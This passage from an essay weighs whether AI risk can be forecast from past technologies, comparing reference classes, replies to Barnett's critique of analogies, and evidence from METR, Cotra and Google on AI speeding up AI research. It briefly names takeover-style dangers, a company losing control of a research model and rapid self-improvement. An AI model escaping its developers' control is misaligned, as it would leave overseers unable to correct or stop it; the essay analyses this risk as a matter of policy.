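The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other organisations that must buy a product, test it and retrain their staff, and weakest for AI companies. An AI company can use its own model for research before releasing it, without any customer's approval. If AI speeds up that research, models could improve very quickly while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy an older version.

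### Software, electricity or rival intelligence

An induction from past technologies to AI assumes that technology is the right class for AI. The forecast depends on which class one chooses, and *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* covers the many things people have compared AI to.

| AI counts as | Earlier members of the class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Encryption, web browsers | It spreads fast, governments struggle to restrict it, and developers fix faults after release |
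| A general-purpose technology | Electricity, the internet | It changes most industries over decades, and people have time to adjust |
| A rival intelligence | Humans, from the point of view of chimpanzees | The more intelligent party decides what happens to the other |

AI belongs to all three classes in some sense, since it runs as software, has uses in almost every industry, and can reason. Planners face the same difficulty when they choose a reference class for a construction project. The class of rival intelligences is the narrowest, with no technologies and hardly any cases of any kind.

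Giving each class some weight seems a natural compromise, but it doesn't end the disagreement. Suppose that someone gives software a weight of 0.5 with no chance of global catastrophe, general-purpose technologies 0.4 with a 1 percent chance, and rival intelligences 0.1 with a 30 percent chance. The numbers are invented. The overall chance is then

(0.5 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.034.

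Almost nine-tenths of that 3.4 percent comes from the class with the smallest weight. Two people who agree about the risk in each class can still differ about fivefold in their forecasts if one gives the comparison with chimpanzees 1 percent of the weight and the other gives it 10 percent. Past cases cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which past cases count.

Specialists disagree about how to classify technologies too. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a split over the use of AI in AI research. Some observers take it as a sign that machines will soon do the research without people, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

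### Barnett's complaint and the replies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) accepts that analogies help to explain a concept, but he thinks that people constantly mistake them for arguments, and that they suggest a specific and credible model of AI where none exists. He adds that people choose analogies for the image they evoke, when they should look for the most natural comparison. He asks why people who worry about AI readily see what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or Google Maps, but do not examine the comparison with chimpanzees as strictly.

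One reader replied that a comparison may make only a single narrow point, which critics miss when they list all the other differences. If someone compares a language model to a mattress for one specific purpose, pointing out that the two are very different does not refute the comparison. Another thought that stating analogies openly helps critics see and attack the basis for a speaker's beliefs, and that forbidding analogies would only hide the same beliefs behind technical language. A third suggested treating analogies as weak evidence, outweighed by models and reference classes.

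The first two replies are good, and they are compatible with Barnett's objection, which is to analogies that stand in for a missing premise. The last is less helpful, because people have to judge which things are alike before they have a reference class. Barnett's demand for equal strictness also applies to the other side, since anyone who compares AI to electricity has likewise chosen one analogy from many.

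The chimpanzee argument would be stricter if it had an explicit premise, perhaps that whoever is much better at planning and invention ends up in control. Readers could then ask two questions that are more useful than whether an AI is like an ape: whether the premise is true among humans, where the cleverest people seldom rule, and whether it holds for a system that people train and can switch off.

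### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Someone who expects AI to break the usual pattern has to name a relevant difference. The claim that AI is different, by itself, could be used to dismiss any precedent, and no evidence about existing systems could count against it. Al-Ghazali's rule for debates is useful here because it requires the objector to show that the difference can affect the outcome.

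The most promising candidate is AI's ability to help build better AI. Earlier technologies have had similar effects. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long designed computer chips on computers. So the question is how large the effect is for AI.

From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining this, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The comparison is with Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, measured by an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

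| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but they think other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI still can't make the most important contributions to training without people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration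 over the next year.

The public cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public evidence is better for the size of the speed-up than for the explanation of it.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such jump then, but did show a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the new training methods a year later. The jurists' test of co-presence and co-absence supports this suspicion, because OpenAI's pace doubled before AI agents were good enough to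 help much with research, so a doubling can happen without them. METR's lower figure for all developers also fits this explanation, though METR suggests others, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a different doubt, that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace. He thinks someone could believe this from the released models alone, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. This argument is weaker against nostalgebraist, who accepts that the pace itself has risen.

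### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what AI must be doing for researchers if it has doubled progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must supply three halves for the total to double, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
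2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a common economic formula makes output proportional to the square root of each. Researchers must then get four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help must keep growing. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about ten times.

Cotra concludes that AI is already helping enormously, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A sceptic can reason in reverse that if it is hard to believe researchers get ten times as much done, it is hard to believe AI has doubled progress. The argument is valid in both directions, so choosing between them requires independent evidence about researchers.

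Anthropic's staff informally estimated their speed-up at about twelve times, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had saved them time. When METR (2026) revisited the question in February, its researchers thought AI now probably made developers faster, but they considered their new data very weak, partly because lower pay had changed who took part.

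In July, METR (2026) analysed a firmer number: Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the same kind of formula holds, their total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In every model METR tried, coding help alone more than doubled output. These estimates assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful for code written by AI. They are fair evidence of a substantial speed-up, but one well short of tenfold.

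### Google's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind assessed its newest model and found no significant speed-up in its own progress (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*). Yet Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported the same year that AI generated half of the new code at Google.

The following month the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Executives also like to describe their products as powerful, and a safety assessment that found a speed-up could oblige the company to take further precautions.

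So the companies differ, and Google's case shows that AI can write half of a company's new code without visibly accelerating its progress. Anthropic's progress has likely accelerated, and AI is probably part of the cause, though how large a part is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

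Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader ability uncertain. Narayanan also points out in his slides that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption can therefore still hold for most of the economy. But it gives little reassurance about dangers that arise before adoption, such as a company losing control of a model it uses for research or having one stolen. For those dangers, faster progress inside AI companies is a relevant difference between AI and electricity.

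### When there is no precedent

When a precedent fails, we lose one reason for a belief, but the other evidence is unchanged. Perhaps AI has no close precedent. It wouldn't follow that fears about it are baseless because nothing like it has ever happened, or that it will end in disaster because nothing has prepared us for it. The analyst who wanted to license AI models put the probability that licences would work at 0.2 before she considered factory machines. If that comparison fails, she should go back to 0.2 rather than to zero.

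Ibn Hazm could treat whatever the texts did not mention as permitted because he believed that God had finished legislating. There is no similar guarantee that the historical record is complete, so the absence of a precedent does not show that something is permitted or forbidden.

Whether something is unprecedented also depends on how one describes it. In 1945 nobody had seen a weapon like the atomic bomb, but people had plenty of experience with espionage and arms races. Likewise, even if there is no precedent for a machine that outthinks its makers, there may be good precedents for companies that hide what they know about a danger, or for export controls that slow a rival down. It is usually better to divide a question about AI into parts and look for a precedent for each.

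Where no precedent exists, the decision depends on the stakes and on direct evidence. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 200 units if some danger is real. It is worth having if the chance of the danger is above 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent. Laplace's 2 percent is above that, so fifty harmless inventions are not enough reason to reject the safeguard. But the same calculation would justify a safeguard against the zip fastener if someone imagined a large enough loss from it. Singling out AI therefore requires evidence of how it could cause the loss, and the findings at Anthropic are a small part of such evidence. The cost of the safeguard should also include the benefits people miss when a useful technology arrives late.

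Uncertainty also favours reversible measures that produce information. A duty to report incidents is easy to repeal and would show regulators what is going wrong. A permanent ban and a promise never to regulate are both harder to justify on so little knowledge.
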